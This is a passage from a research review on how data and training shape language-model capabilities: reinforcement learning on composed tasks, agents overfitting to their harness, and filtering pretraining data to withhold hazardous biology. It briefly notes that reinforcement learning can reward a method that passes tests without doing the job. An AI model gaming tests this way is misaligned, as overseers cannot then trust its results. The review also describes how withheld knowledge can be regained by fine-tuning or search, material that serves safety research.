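Even 0.1% of 10 billion pretraining tokens is 10 million tokens, so a developer can't assume that a few documents about an unfamiliar subject will be enough. The 1% figure is probably not a general threshold. Gu and colleagues found that the share needed to learn facts depends on the model's size and the rest of the data mix, and the same may be true here.

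On problems with up to 10 operations, the networks of calculations in the models' correct answers closely resembled ones from the familiar setting. On longer problems, the models more often produced new arrangements, especially when pretraining had included enough of the new setting. The pretraining data supplied the basic steps, and reinforcement learning helped the models combine them.

### Separating whole solutions from primitives

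Two models can both fail a task for different reasons and so need different training. Qu proposes measuring two quantities before reinforcement learning begins. Full-solution support is the chance that the model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts. Primitive coverage is its ability to carry out each step when someone tells it which step to do and supplies the intermediate result. Qu uses the weakest step as the score:

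coverage = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₘ)

Here qⱼ is the success rate on step j, and m is the number of steps. If a model gets one step right 99% of the time and another 5% of the time, its coverage is 5%, because most of its solutions fail at the weaker step.

Coverage and support define three main regimes. When both are high, reinforcement learning can amplify solutions that the model already finds. When coverage is high but support is low, the model has trouble combining the steps, so it is composition-limited. When both are low, the model probably lacks at least one step and is acquisition-limited.

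The first section described Qu's fine-tuned models, which had to rotate a five-digit string and add three to its first digit. Rotating 41725 by one place gives 17254, and adding three to the first digit then gives 47254. Qu applied the same reinforcement learning to each model and measured the results on problems that combine the two operations:

| What Qwen3-1.7B had learned | Regime | pass@1, before and after | pass@64, before and after |
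|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | Acquisition-limited | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations separately | Composition-limited | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | Moving towards amplification | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | Amplification | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

The model that could only do rotation could turn 41725 into 17254 but could not continue, so no answer earned a reward. The model that could do both operations could also change 17254 into 47254 when asked to do only that, but it never combined the two steps, so reinforcement learning didn't help it either. With 100 examples combining both operations, the model occasionally reached 47254 by itself, which gave reinforcement learning correct answers to reward. With 300, it usually succeeded before reinforcement learning, which mainly removed its remaining errors.

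Reinforcement learning can work even when a model's initial success rate is very close to zero. Gemma-3-1B failed every test problem before training, but reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. The model had occasionally solved practice problems, as mentioned in the first section, so training had some successes to reward. A tester who had seen only the failures would have wrongly predicted that the model couldn't learn the task.

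Measuring primitives can mislead in the other direction. Qu taught another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rotation and then gave it 300 examples that combined rotation with adding three, but no separate practice at adding three. When asked only to add three, the model succeeded 1% of the time. Yet it succeeded in 0.5% of attempts at the combined problems before reinforcement learning, and in 39.9% afterward. The model could evidently use the operation as part of a longer solution but not on its own. Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show that primitive coverage improves predictions once full-solution support is known.

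For more natural tasks, Qu suggests giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. If the model almost never solves a problem alone but usually finishes when given two steps, its main difficulty is probably starting. A developer could then provide examples of good openings instead of training the model on every operation.

Other composition experiments show how much the starting point matters. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four string functions in a row. Models trained directly with reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. A short stage of supervised training on combinations of functions brought accuracy to about 40% with all 21 functions and 48% with the 11 that preserve a string's length. Reinforcement learning then raised these figures to about 50% and 61%. The direct approach had done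 worse despite using twice as many tokens.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports an apparent conflict with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. Its models learned to solve longer chains of calculations through reinforcement learning if fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, they did not improve, even though they had all the separate skills. The difficulty of the practice problems may explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs of functions, which their model could sometimes solve, while *Select and Improve* used chains of three to five parts from the start.

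Practising skills separately seems to prepare models poorly for problems that combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on single mathematical skills above 69%, but models that had mastered two skills usually failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, with much less benefit in the other direction. This suggests that agents would learn more from practising whole workflows, in which the result of a database search determines the next action, than from practising the search command alone.

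### Preparing a model with mid-training and reasoning habits

If reinforcement learning needs a few successes to start from, an earlier training stage can supply them. Zhang and colleagues compared mid-training with reinforcement learning using equal amounts of compute. They estimated that one reinforcement learning problem with six attempts takes as much compute as about 20,000 tokens of mid-training. All the models were pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations, and both later stages used problems with 11 to 14. The models saw worked solutions in mid-training but had to find their own in reinforcement learning.

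The best split between mid-training and reinforcement learning depended on how hard the problems were. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, spending most of the budget on mid-training worked best, and adding a little reinforcement learning gave the highest pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, a modest amount of mid-training followed by heavier spending on reinforcement learning worked better. Such a combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Worked solutions seem to have brought the next level of difficulty within the models' reach, and their own attempts helped them go further.

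A larger model doesn't necessarily need less of this preparation. Bansal and colleagues found that direct reinforcement learning improved their 1-billion-weight model less on competition mathematics than on easier word problems. A 4-billion-weight model trained on the same text scored higher on competition mathematics both before and after reinforcement learning, but it improved no more than the smaller model. When they first trained the smaller model on another 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning, reinforcement learning improved it much more. Increasing the number of attempts per problem did not change the final result.

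A model's general reasoning habits also affect how much it can gain from reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) identifies four useful habits: checking results, backtracking after a mistake, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the answer.

Checking results, backtracking and reasoning backwards can all help a model play Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Suppose the model has to make 99 from 95, 14 and 18, and first tries 95 + 14 − 18, which gives 91. A model that checks its result will detect the error and can go back to try 95 + 18 − 14, which works. A model that reasons backwards can subtract 95 from 99, set itself the goal of making 4, and find 18 − 14.

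Checking and backtracking let a model make several tries within one response. If each try has a 20% chance of being right, a model that can recognise a correct result and makes up to five independent tries succeeds 67% of the time. Reinforcement learning will then favour responses that include checks, because they more often end in a correct answer, but only if the model already produces some responses with checks.

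To test whether the habits cause the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues used a small amount of fine-tuning to teach the habits to models that lacked them. Those models then gained much more from reinforcement learning. This supports the idea that the habits cause the improvement, though different tasks may depend on different habits. For example, checking is especially useful in Countdown, where a wrong sum is easy to spot, but it would help less with a historical claim that the model can't look up.

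Such differences may explain why similar-sized models respond differently to the same training. In *OctoThinker Revisiting Mid Training In the Era of RL Scaling*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, each with about 3 billion weights, behaved very differently during reinforcement learning. According to Zhang and colleagues, later work by the same team brought Llama's results close to those of stronger Qwen models by adding mid-training on structured reasoning. A model that gains little from reinforcement learning may therefore need different data beforehand rather than a different training method.

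### What small experiments show about larger models

Small synthetic experiments are good at establishing causes. When Zhang and colleagues change only the share of one setting, or Qu adds only 100 combined examples, they know what caused the difference in the results. Such experiments can also show that an outcome is possible. Yuan and colleagues needed only one clear case to show that reinforcement learning can produce gains that extra sampling from the earlier model doesn't match.

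Experiments on small models are much less useful for predicting the limits of frontier models. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is trained on trillions of tokens from many subjects, so it may occasionally succeed at tasks that a small model never solves. Its developer can also run reinforcement learning for much longer and keep adding harder problems. Qu's models received only 150 updates on one narrow task, so their failure to improve doesn't show whether a model with broader training would have found a first success and built on it.

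The string problems also have a known list of steps and one correct answer, while a software project may allow many designs and have tests that miss important errors. Reinforcement learning can then reward a method that passes the tests without doing the job. Rewarding correct intermediate steps can help, and it raised pass@1 by 4% to 5% on Zhang and colleagues' harder problems, but they could check those steps automatically.

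Tests on larger models in 2026 gave mixed results. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. After reinforcement learning on these pairs, models did better on chains of three problems than models trained on the original problems alone:

| Model size, in weights | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
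| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These are large gains on chains longer than those the models were trained on. But the figures are average accuracy over eight attempts, and the models trained on single problems already solved many of the chains. The improvement could therefore come largely from solving those same chains more reliably.

In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) reached a more negative conclusion using program-writing tasks and models of up to 32 billion weights. A handful of demonstrations taught composition if no shortcut could replace the full sequence of steps, but ten times as many had no effect if they allowed shortcuts. Reinforcement learning preserved the skill but did not extend it to deeper combinations. That finding disagrees with Yuan and colleagues'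 results on longer chains of functions. Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, since Ma and Anand also tested models with 4 and 8 billion weights.

A decisive test would need a large model with known pretraining data, a long course of reinforcement learning, and many attempts at the same problems before and after. Changes in training methods may make the results harder to interpret. Song and colleagues trained a model with 124 million weights, mixing worked solutions into both pretraining and reinforcement learning. With the same computing budget, it was more accurate and solved more of the puzzles within 16 attempts than models trained in separate stages. Because a model trained this way keeps seeing demonstrations while it practises, researchers would need further comparison runs to tell whether the demonstrations or the practice had produced a new skill.

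## Do agents learn the task or the interface they were trained in?

Agents learn both the task and habits that work only in the software they trained in. When that software changes, an agent can lose most of its measured skill even though the task is the same. Training with several versions of the software prevents much of this loss.

### What a harness contains

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs a program, called a harness, that turns some of that text into actions. The harness gives the model instructions and a list of tools, runs the tool calls the model writes, and returns the results. Claude Code and Codex are examples.

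*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into five parts. The system prompt contains the standing instructions. The tool interface sets the tool names and the call format. Observations are the results returned to the agent, including their layout. Context management determines how much of the earlier work the agent can still see, and the workflow sets the order of steps and the rule for stopping.

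A skill can become tied to details of the interface it was trained in. If every example in supervised fine-tuning runs commands through a tool called `bash`, the model can learn to produce that name without using the list of tools in its prompt. Nothing in training corrects this, because the name never changes. Reinforcement learning in a single harness has the same weakness, since every successful attempt contains that harness's calls.

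### One repair in two harnesses

Suppose a website sometimes shows an empty last page of search results. The fault is on line 12 of a file called `pager.py`, which calculates the number of pages:

`return total // size + 1`

Here `//` means division rounded down. With 20 results and 10 per page, the line gives 3 pages instead of 2. The correct version is

`return (total + size - 1) // size`

The table shows this repair in two simplified harnesses. One, like the lightweight mini-swe-agent, does everything through shell commands. The other, like the larger OpenHands, has more specialised tools.

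| Step | Shell harness | Harness with an editor |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file | `bash("cat pager.py")` | `file_editor(action="view", path="pager.py")` |
| Result | The text of the file | The text, with a number before each line |
| Change line 12 | `bash("sed -i ... pager.py")` | `file_editor(action="replace", old="...", new="...")` |
| Run the tests | `bash("pytest")` | `execute_bash("pytest")` |
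| Finish | `bash("submit")` | `finish()` |

An agent trained in the shell harness may fully understand the fault when it works in the other harness. But it will probably begin by calling `bash`, which doesn't exist there, and get an error. If it then finds the editor, the editor shows line 12 with the number 12 in front of it. In training, the agent could copy text from a file exactly as it appeared. If it does that here, it includes the line number in the text to replace, the editor finds no match, and the edit fails. Even after a successful repair, the agent may type `submit` into the shell while the harness waits for `finish()`.

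An agent can recover from some of these mistakes by reading the error messages. If it doesn't recover, a test that counts only completed repairs scores it zero, the same as an agent that never found the fault.

### Training in one harness and testing in another

Peng, Yao and colleagues measured this effect in *Orchard* (May 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on about 12,000 records of a stronger model repairing software. One copy learned from records made in mini-swe-agent, and another from records made in OpenHands. Both copies had the same problem source, stronger model and training procedure. They then tested both copies in both harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, the set of Python repair problems described earlier.

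| Harness used in training | Solved in mini-swe-agent | Solved in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model solved 22.0% of the problems in OpenHands. Thousands of demonstrations in mini-swe-agent therefore made it no better at repairing software in OpenHands, and possibly slightly worse, though a drop of three points on a 500-problem test could be chance.

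Peng and colleagues conclude that the model had not learned skills that work in any harness, but their larger training run suggests that some skills can carry over from one harness to another. That run used about 107,000 records, 12,213 from OpenHands and the rest from mini-swe-agent, and the resulting model solved 64.3% of the problems in mini-swe-agent and 62.1% in OpenHands. Training on a similar number of OpenHands records alone had produced a score of only 53.5%, so the mini-swe-agent records apparently improved the model's work in OpenHands once it also knew how to use that harness. The model trained only in mini-swe-agent may likewise have learned a good deal about repairing software but been unable to apply it through an unfamiliar interface.

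Other developers' models show the same problem. Scale-SWE, an openly available coding model, solved 64.0% of the problems in its home harness, but its tool calls were so malformed in two other harnesses that Peng and colleagues could not give it a valid score there. OpenSWE-32B fell from 62.4% in its home harness to 54.9% in mini-swe-agent and 3.6% in a third harness, Kimi-CLI. The model from the larger Orchard run was not trained in Kimi-CLI either, but it solved 45.0% there.

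### Why another experiment found some transfer

*OpenForge RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, July 2026) reported a milder result. The researchers trained the same Qwen model on everyday office tasks, such as reading email and updating support tickets, using fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. They trained one version only in a harness called ZeroClaw, and another in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex.

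| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training in ZeroClaw alone raised scores in the two unseen harnesses by 3.3 and 4.6 points. Training in all three harnesses raised those scores by 9.5 and 20.3 points and even improved the score in ZeroClaw.

Much of the apparent disagreement with Orchard comes from the choice of comparison. Yu and colleagues emphasise the gain over an untrained model, while Peng and colleagues emphasise the gap between familiar and unfamiliar harnesses. We can put both on one scale by asking how much of the available gain carries over:

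share carried over = (score after training elsewhere − untrained score) / (score after training that included the test harness − untrained score)

The share of the gain that carried over is 3.3/9.5, or 35%, for OpenClaw and 4.6/20.3, or 23%, for Codex. For Orchard's test in OpenHands, it is (19.0 − 22.0)/(53.5 − 22.0), or about −10%. Most of the gain failed to carry over in both experiments, although Orchard's result is clearly worse.

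The amount of imitation may explain part of the remaining difference. Orchard's models learned from about 12,000 demonstrations, while Yu and colleagues used fewer than 900, followed by practice on 343 tasks. Imitating a single format for longer probably makes the habit harder to break. ZeroClaw is also a lightweight version of OpenClaw, so some habits may work in both, though this can't explain the gain in Codex. The tasks also differed, and neither experiment separates these causes.

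### Changing only the tools

Complete harnesses differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which habit failed. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026), which describes a coding agent, distinguishes three kinds of overfitting. With format overfitting, changing the call format makes the model write more calls that the software can't read. With context-structure overfitting, the model behaves worse when the harness arranges earlier messages differently. With control-flow overfitting, the model depends on the harness to prompt it to reflect or tell it when to stop, and plans badly without that help.

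Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, isolated changes to the tools. They used ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. They trained small Qwen models with reinforcement learning on one set of tools, then tested them with the same tools under new names or in new groups. The three versions express the same action differently:

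| Tools | Call that moves the agent to drawer 1 |
|---|---|
| Original, 13 tools | `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` |
| Renamed, 13 tools | `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` |
| Renamed and combined, 5 tools | `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` |

The prompt always described the current tools, so the agents had the information they needed to adapt. In the simplest harness, which gave each tool a one-line description, agents based on the 7-billion-weight model handled renamed tools but not combined ones. After training on the original tools with one reinforcement learning method, the agent completed only 2.7% of tasks with the combined tools, down from 13.5% before that training.

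With a second training method, the agent's score fell by 47.8 points, and 81.2% of its calls had an invalid form. Many of these calls were sensible actions, such as `GoTo("countertop 1")` or `GoToLocation("shelf 1")`, but used names from neither the old tools nor the new ones. The agent could apparently still choose to go somewhere but could no longer express that choice in a form the game accepted.

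Kim and colleagues also built a more informative harness. It included descriptions of when each tool works and how it combines with others, and after every step it listed the tools the agent could use and the object the agent was carrying. When the tools changed, an agent trained in this harness lost only 17.3 points, falling from 86.9% to 69.6%, and 95.7% of its calls had a valid form. The list of usable tools helped little without the longer descriptions. An agent that had only the list lost 45.2 points.

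One explanation is that the agent learned to read the descriptions during training because they were useful, and kept reading them after the change. The agent also had more help during the test, which could account for some of its advantage. But help during the test can't easily replace help during training. In a separate comparison with unchanged tools, one model scored 22.5 points higher when it had trained with the informative harness than when Kim and colleagues supplied that harness only after training.

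The pattern was similar in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The success rate of an agent trained in a minimal harness fell from 54.7% to 33.5% after its tools changed. Both experiments used models with at most 7 billion weights, so larger models may adapt better, though the Orchard results, from a model with 30 billion weights, show that size alone doesn't remove the problem.

### Practising in many harnesses

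Developers can vary the details of an interface during training so that a model is less likely to depend on them. KAT-Coder-V2.5's developers randomly rewrote tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompts without changing what the tools did. They also ran reinforcement learning in mini-swe-agent, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenHands.

In an October 2026 paper, Bai and colleagues examined how much variety an agent needs. They wrote three versions of each of the five parts of a harness, which gives 243 (3⁵) possible harnesses. One version of the tool interface, for example, replaced the tools' names with meaningless ones and added tools that did nothing.

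They trained on 18 of the 243 harnesses, chosen so that every version of each part appeared equally often, as did every pair of versions from different parts. Any two parts have 3 × 3 = 9 such pairs, so a balanced set must contain a multiple of nine harnesses. A standard result in the design of experiments also requires at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11. The smallest number that meets both conditions is 18, so each pair appears twice.

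For a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, the results on one set of office tasks were:

| Training | Original harness | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness only | 59.8% | 48.1% | 46.0% |
| 18 harnesses | 59.6% | 58.6% | 49.6% |

Varied practice almost eliminated the loss in unseen combinations and barely lowered the score in the original harness. Training in one harness had also helped somewhat in the other harnesses, since the untrained model scored lower, at 34.8% in the unseen combinations and 37.6% in Claude Code. The gain from variety was smaller in Claude Code, probably because the unseen combinations, unlike Claude Code, were made of familiar parts. On another benchmark, PinchBench, training in one harness did not improve the score in Claude Code, which was 51.5% before training, 50.3% after training in one harness and 59.8% after training in 18.

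More variety did not always help. When Bai and colleagues trained a smaller model on all 243 harnesses with the same amount of computation, it did worse than when trained on the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the harnesses used for the test. The training run covered 4,800 pairings of a task with a harness, which is about 267 for each of 18 harnesses but only 20 for each of 243, and 20 may have been too few. A model trained on a random set of 18 also did worse than one trained on the balanced set, scoring 47.9% against 52.8% in the unseen combinations.

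### Comparing agents fairly

A score measures a model together with its harness. OpenSWE-32B and the model from the larger Orchard run score about the same in OpenHands, at 62.4% and 62.1%, but in Kimi-CLI they score 3.6% and 45.0%. A tester who tried Scale-SWE only outside the harness it was trained in might conclude that it can't repair software at all.

Changing the harness can also reveal a skill. Peng and colleagues trained another agent for office tasks and gave it three attempts at each. With the same weights, it solved 59.6% of the tasks at least once in a simple harness and 73.9% in ZeroClaw.

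Even one sentence in the instructions can change a score. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested two versions of an agent built on Codex. One was told to continue until the task was complete. The other was told to stop and report any difficulty, after which a simple script gave no advice and just told it to carry on. Across four combinations of model and reasoning effort, the second version scored 1.4 to 7.3 points higher on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. It also did better in seven of eight comparisons on mazes, but showed no consistent change on command-line tasks.

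An agent designed specifically for ARC-AGI-3 still did better. Rodionov closed roughly 34% to 60% of this gap by having the script, instead of the model, restart a game after a loss. The model already had written instructions about when to restart, so the change added no knowledge of the game. It seems to have helped the agent follow those instructions. The improved agents also cost more to run, so extra computation may account for part of the gain.

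The purpose of a comparison determines what it should hold fixed to be fair. A tester comparing harnesses should keep the model, tasks and number of attempts the same and report the cost, as Rodionov did. Someone choosing a product can reasonably run each model in the harness its developer recommends, but the comparison is then between combinations of model and harness.

Using the same harness for every model doesn't make a comparison between them neutral. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* compares models in Claude Code, one of the harnesses KAT-Coder-V2.5 was trained in. On software repair, KAT-Coder-V2.5 came second to Claude Opus 4.8, whose developer, Anthropic, also makes Claude Code. A model with less training in Claude Code could be just as good at repairing software and still score lower.

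A better test runs every model in several harnesses, including at least one that none of them used in training. Testers usually can't check which harnesses a commercial model was trained in, but they can write a new harness or rename the tools in an existing one. They should keep the tasks, time limits and available information the same. To measure what training added, they also need the untrained model's score in each harness, because some harnesses are harder for every model.

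Testers should also count malformed calls separately from other failures. In ALFWorld, most calls from the agent in the simplest harness had an invalid form, so practice with the new tools would probably have helped it. The agent in the informative harness usually wrote valid calls, and its remaining difficulty was deciding what to do next. About a third of its valid calls were for actions that were impossible at that moment, such as using an object it wasn't holding.

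## Can a capability be prevented by leaving its data out?

Leaving data out can keep a model from learning specialised facts, and the model is then slower to pick them up in later training. It works less well for skills the model can learn from other data.

Developers filter training data mainly for safety. The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify them and the developer can't recall them. Filtering also directly tests the claim that data determine capabilities, since researchers can remove a subject, train a model from scratch, and see what it can no longer do. Kandpal and colleagues did this for individual trivia questions, and more recent experiments have removed whole subjects.

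### How a filter chooses what to remove

A filter uses a program called a classifier to score how likely each document is to contain the unwanted subject, then removes every document that scores above a threshold.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a two-stage filter to remove text related to biological weapons. The first stage used a list of specialised terms and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of documents. The second stage was a small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other text. It processed only the remaining documents, so it used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

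In the mid-training data, the filter removed 2% of documents at a threshold of 0.5 and 5% when the threshold was lowered to about 0.01. The list of terms alone removed 9.4%. Stricter settings catch more hazardous text but also discard more useful text, such as a public health article that contains two of the listed terms.

Two measures describe this trade:

recall = unwanted documents removed / all unwanted documents

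precision = unwanted documents removed / all documents removed

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier has 44% precision at 98% recall. If a collection contained 1,000 hazardous documents, the filter would remove 980 of them and miss 20. Because only 44% of the documents it removes are hazardous, it would also discard about 1,250 harmless ones. Raising the threshold for removal would save some of the harmless documents but let more hazardous ones through.

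The 20 missed documents may do little harm if each fact in them appears too rarely for the model to learn. But models can learn a surprising amount from very little data. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

### Withholding hazardous biology

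O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They measured hazardous knowledge with public four-option questions about subjects related to biological weapons. Experts wrote the questions so that the answers themselves were fairly harmless.

The original test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. Its answer is the option it gives the highest probability after adjusting for length.

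| Test | No filter | List of terms only | List, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Hazardous biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

Random guessing scores about 25%, so filtering removed all the hazardous knowledge that the harder format could detect. When the options were shown together, filtering removed a little under half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, though some of the remaining advantage may come from test-taking tricks. Filtering barely changed general performance.

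The unfiltered model was weak because O'Brien and colleagues stopped increasing its training once it reached 50% on the original test, so the filter had only modest knowledge to remove. A frontier model has far more related knowledge from which it might work out an answer.

The filtered models also resisted learning the withheld subject through further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on text about it for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models resisted more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not teach them the subject.

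This difference fits the earlier distinction between capabilities a model lacks and those it rarely shows. A safeguard added after pretraining often suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights, so a little training can bring that knowledge back. A model trained on filtered data has to learn the facts for the first time.

But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what the model processed in its original training, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not a large amount. They expect good text on a hazardous subject to be harder to obtain than computing time. Their harmless substitute came from a project whose datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost is a much more serious obstacle for an individual than for a well-funded organisation.

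Filtering offered little protection when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When a prompt included the relevant abstract, filtered models did well. They could still use facts they had not learned in training, just as a model can answer a question about a rare fact after looking it up.

A filtered agent with a search tool may therefore regain much of what the filter withheld. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same tool could find the information without the model. This seems right for a single fact, but a model may save that person time by connecting facts from many sources. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted subject, made models worse at using the abstracts,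 so they recommend combining it with filtering.

The same weakness could be useful for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. The developer could train the model without the hazardous facts and give trusted researchers access to a database that contains them.

### Removing words instead of documents

Unwanted text often appears inside harmless documents. One article in Rathi and Radford's data describes a system for growing vegetables in water and briefly mentions foodborne illness. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, but a token filter can remove just the medical words.

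Rathi and Radford tested this by trying to keep models from learning medicine while preserving biology. Medicine served as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A classifier labelled every token as medical or not, and training then ignored the medical ones:

L = −(1/N) × Σ m × log p(token | the text before it)

This is the pretraining loss from the first section with m added, where m is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In one version, the model still receives the medical tokens as context for later words. In the other, a blank marker replaces them, so the model never receives them.

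Token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical ability. Its effect also grew with model size, across models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Rathi and Radford express this as a slowdown. An unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the computation to predict medical text as well as their largest document-filtered model, and less than one seven-thousandth to match the model trained with blank markers.

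On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their written answers were often fluent nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably fall, though token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology.

These results depend on accurate labels. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and when Rathi and Radford flipped more labels at random, even small increases in error made filtering much less effective. A lower threshold can compensate by removing nearly all the medical text, but it also removes a good deal of other text. A large model can still learn the other subjects from what remains, though general performance was worse at every model size they tested.

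It is also uncertain whether filtering will keep getting more effective in larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. One possible sign of this is that larger filtered models needed less medical text, as a share of their original training, to catch up with unfiltered ones.

### Confining knowledge to one part of the model

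Shilov and colleagues assume that any filter will miss something. Their method, knowledge localisation, leaves the unwanted text in the training data but tries to confine what the model learns from it to a small set of reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

The method treats text in three ways:

- Text that the classifier confidently labels as unwanted changes only the reserved weights.
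- Some of the harmless text trains the model with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learns to work without them.
- All other text trains the whole model normally.

Any unwanted documents that the classifier misses end up in the last group. By then, the reserved weights have begun to specialise in the unwanted subject, so a missed document on that subject mostly changes those weights too. Setting them to zero then removes most of what the model learned from the document.

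Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they zeroed the weights reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the amount left unlabelled. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it.

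They then tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They compared their method, knowledge localisation, with two filters, one that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, knowledge localisation left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It needed roughly 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

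Relearning biology was about equally slow after all three methods. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text after either knowledge localisation or the strict filter, and 85 million after the narrower filter. It needed only 13 million after a method that tries to erase knowledge once training is finished. The main advantage of knowledge localisation is therefore that it tolerates labelling mistakes and preserves knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It also produces two versions of the model from a single training run, one with the knowledge and one without. The evidence so far comes from small models, and Shilov and colleagues measured how well these models predicted text, not what they could do.

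### Training against the removed text

Filters normally discard the text they remove, but *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of it to train the model in the opposite direction. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a different approach, adding documents with false information about the hazardous subject, but this often raised their filtered models' test scores. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess.

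Like Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as the subject to withhold. Their filter removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one suppression step on the most medical quarter of the removed text. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

ordinary: θ ← θ − η × ∇L(kept text)

suppression: θ ← θ + c × η × ∇L(removed text)

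Here θ stands for the model's weights, η for the step size and ∇L for the gradient of the loss. Changing the sign makes the removed text less probable. The number c sets the strength of suppression and was 3 for the largest model and 5 for the others.

Glarou and Jaggi then trained each finished model on medical research articles. They counted how many tokens it needed before it could predict such articles as well as a model that had never been filtered:

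| Model size, in weights | Document filtering alone | Token filtering | DETER | DETER compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

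At the largest size, suppression hardly affected the prediction of general text, and it hurt performance on biology only slightly more than document filtering did. Active suppression therefore has an effect that removing data does not, at least in models of this size.

However, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the largest model had processed in pretraining, and far less than the 85 million or more in the Wikipedia experiment. The two tests also measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi's models learned from educational web pages, so a small sample of research articles may have taught them the style of such articles before much medicine. On medical questions, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest runs. The factor of 20 is a fair comparison between methods within one experiment, but it is weak evidence of how hard it would be to regain useful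 medical knowledge.

### Why facts are easier to withhold than general skills

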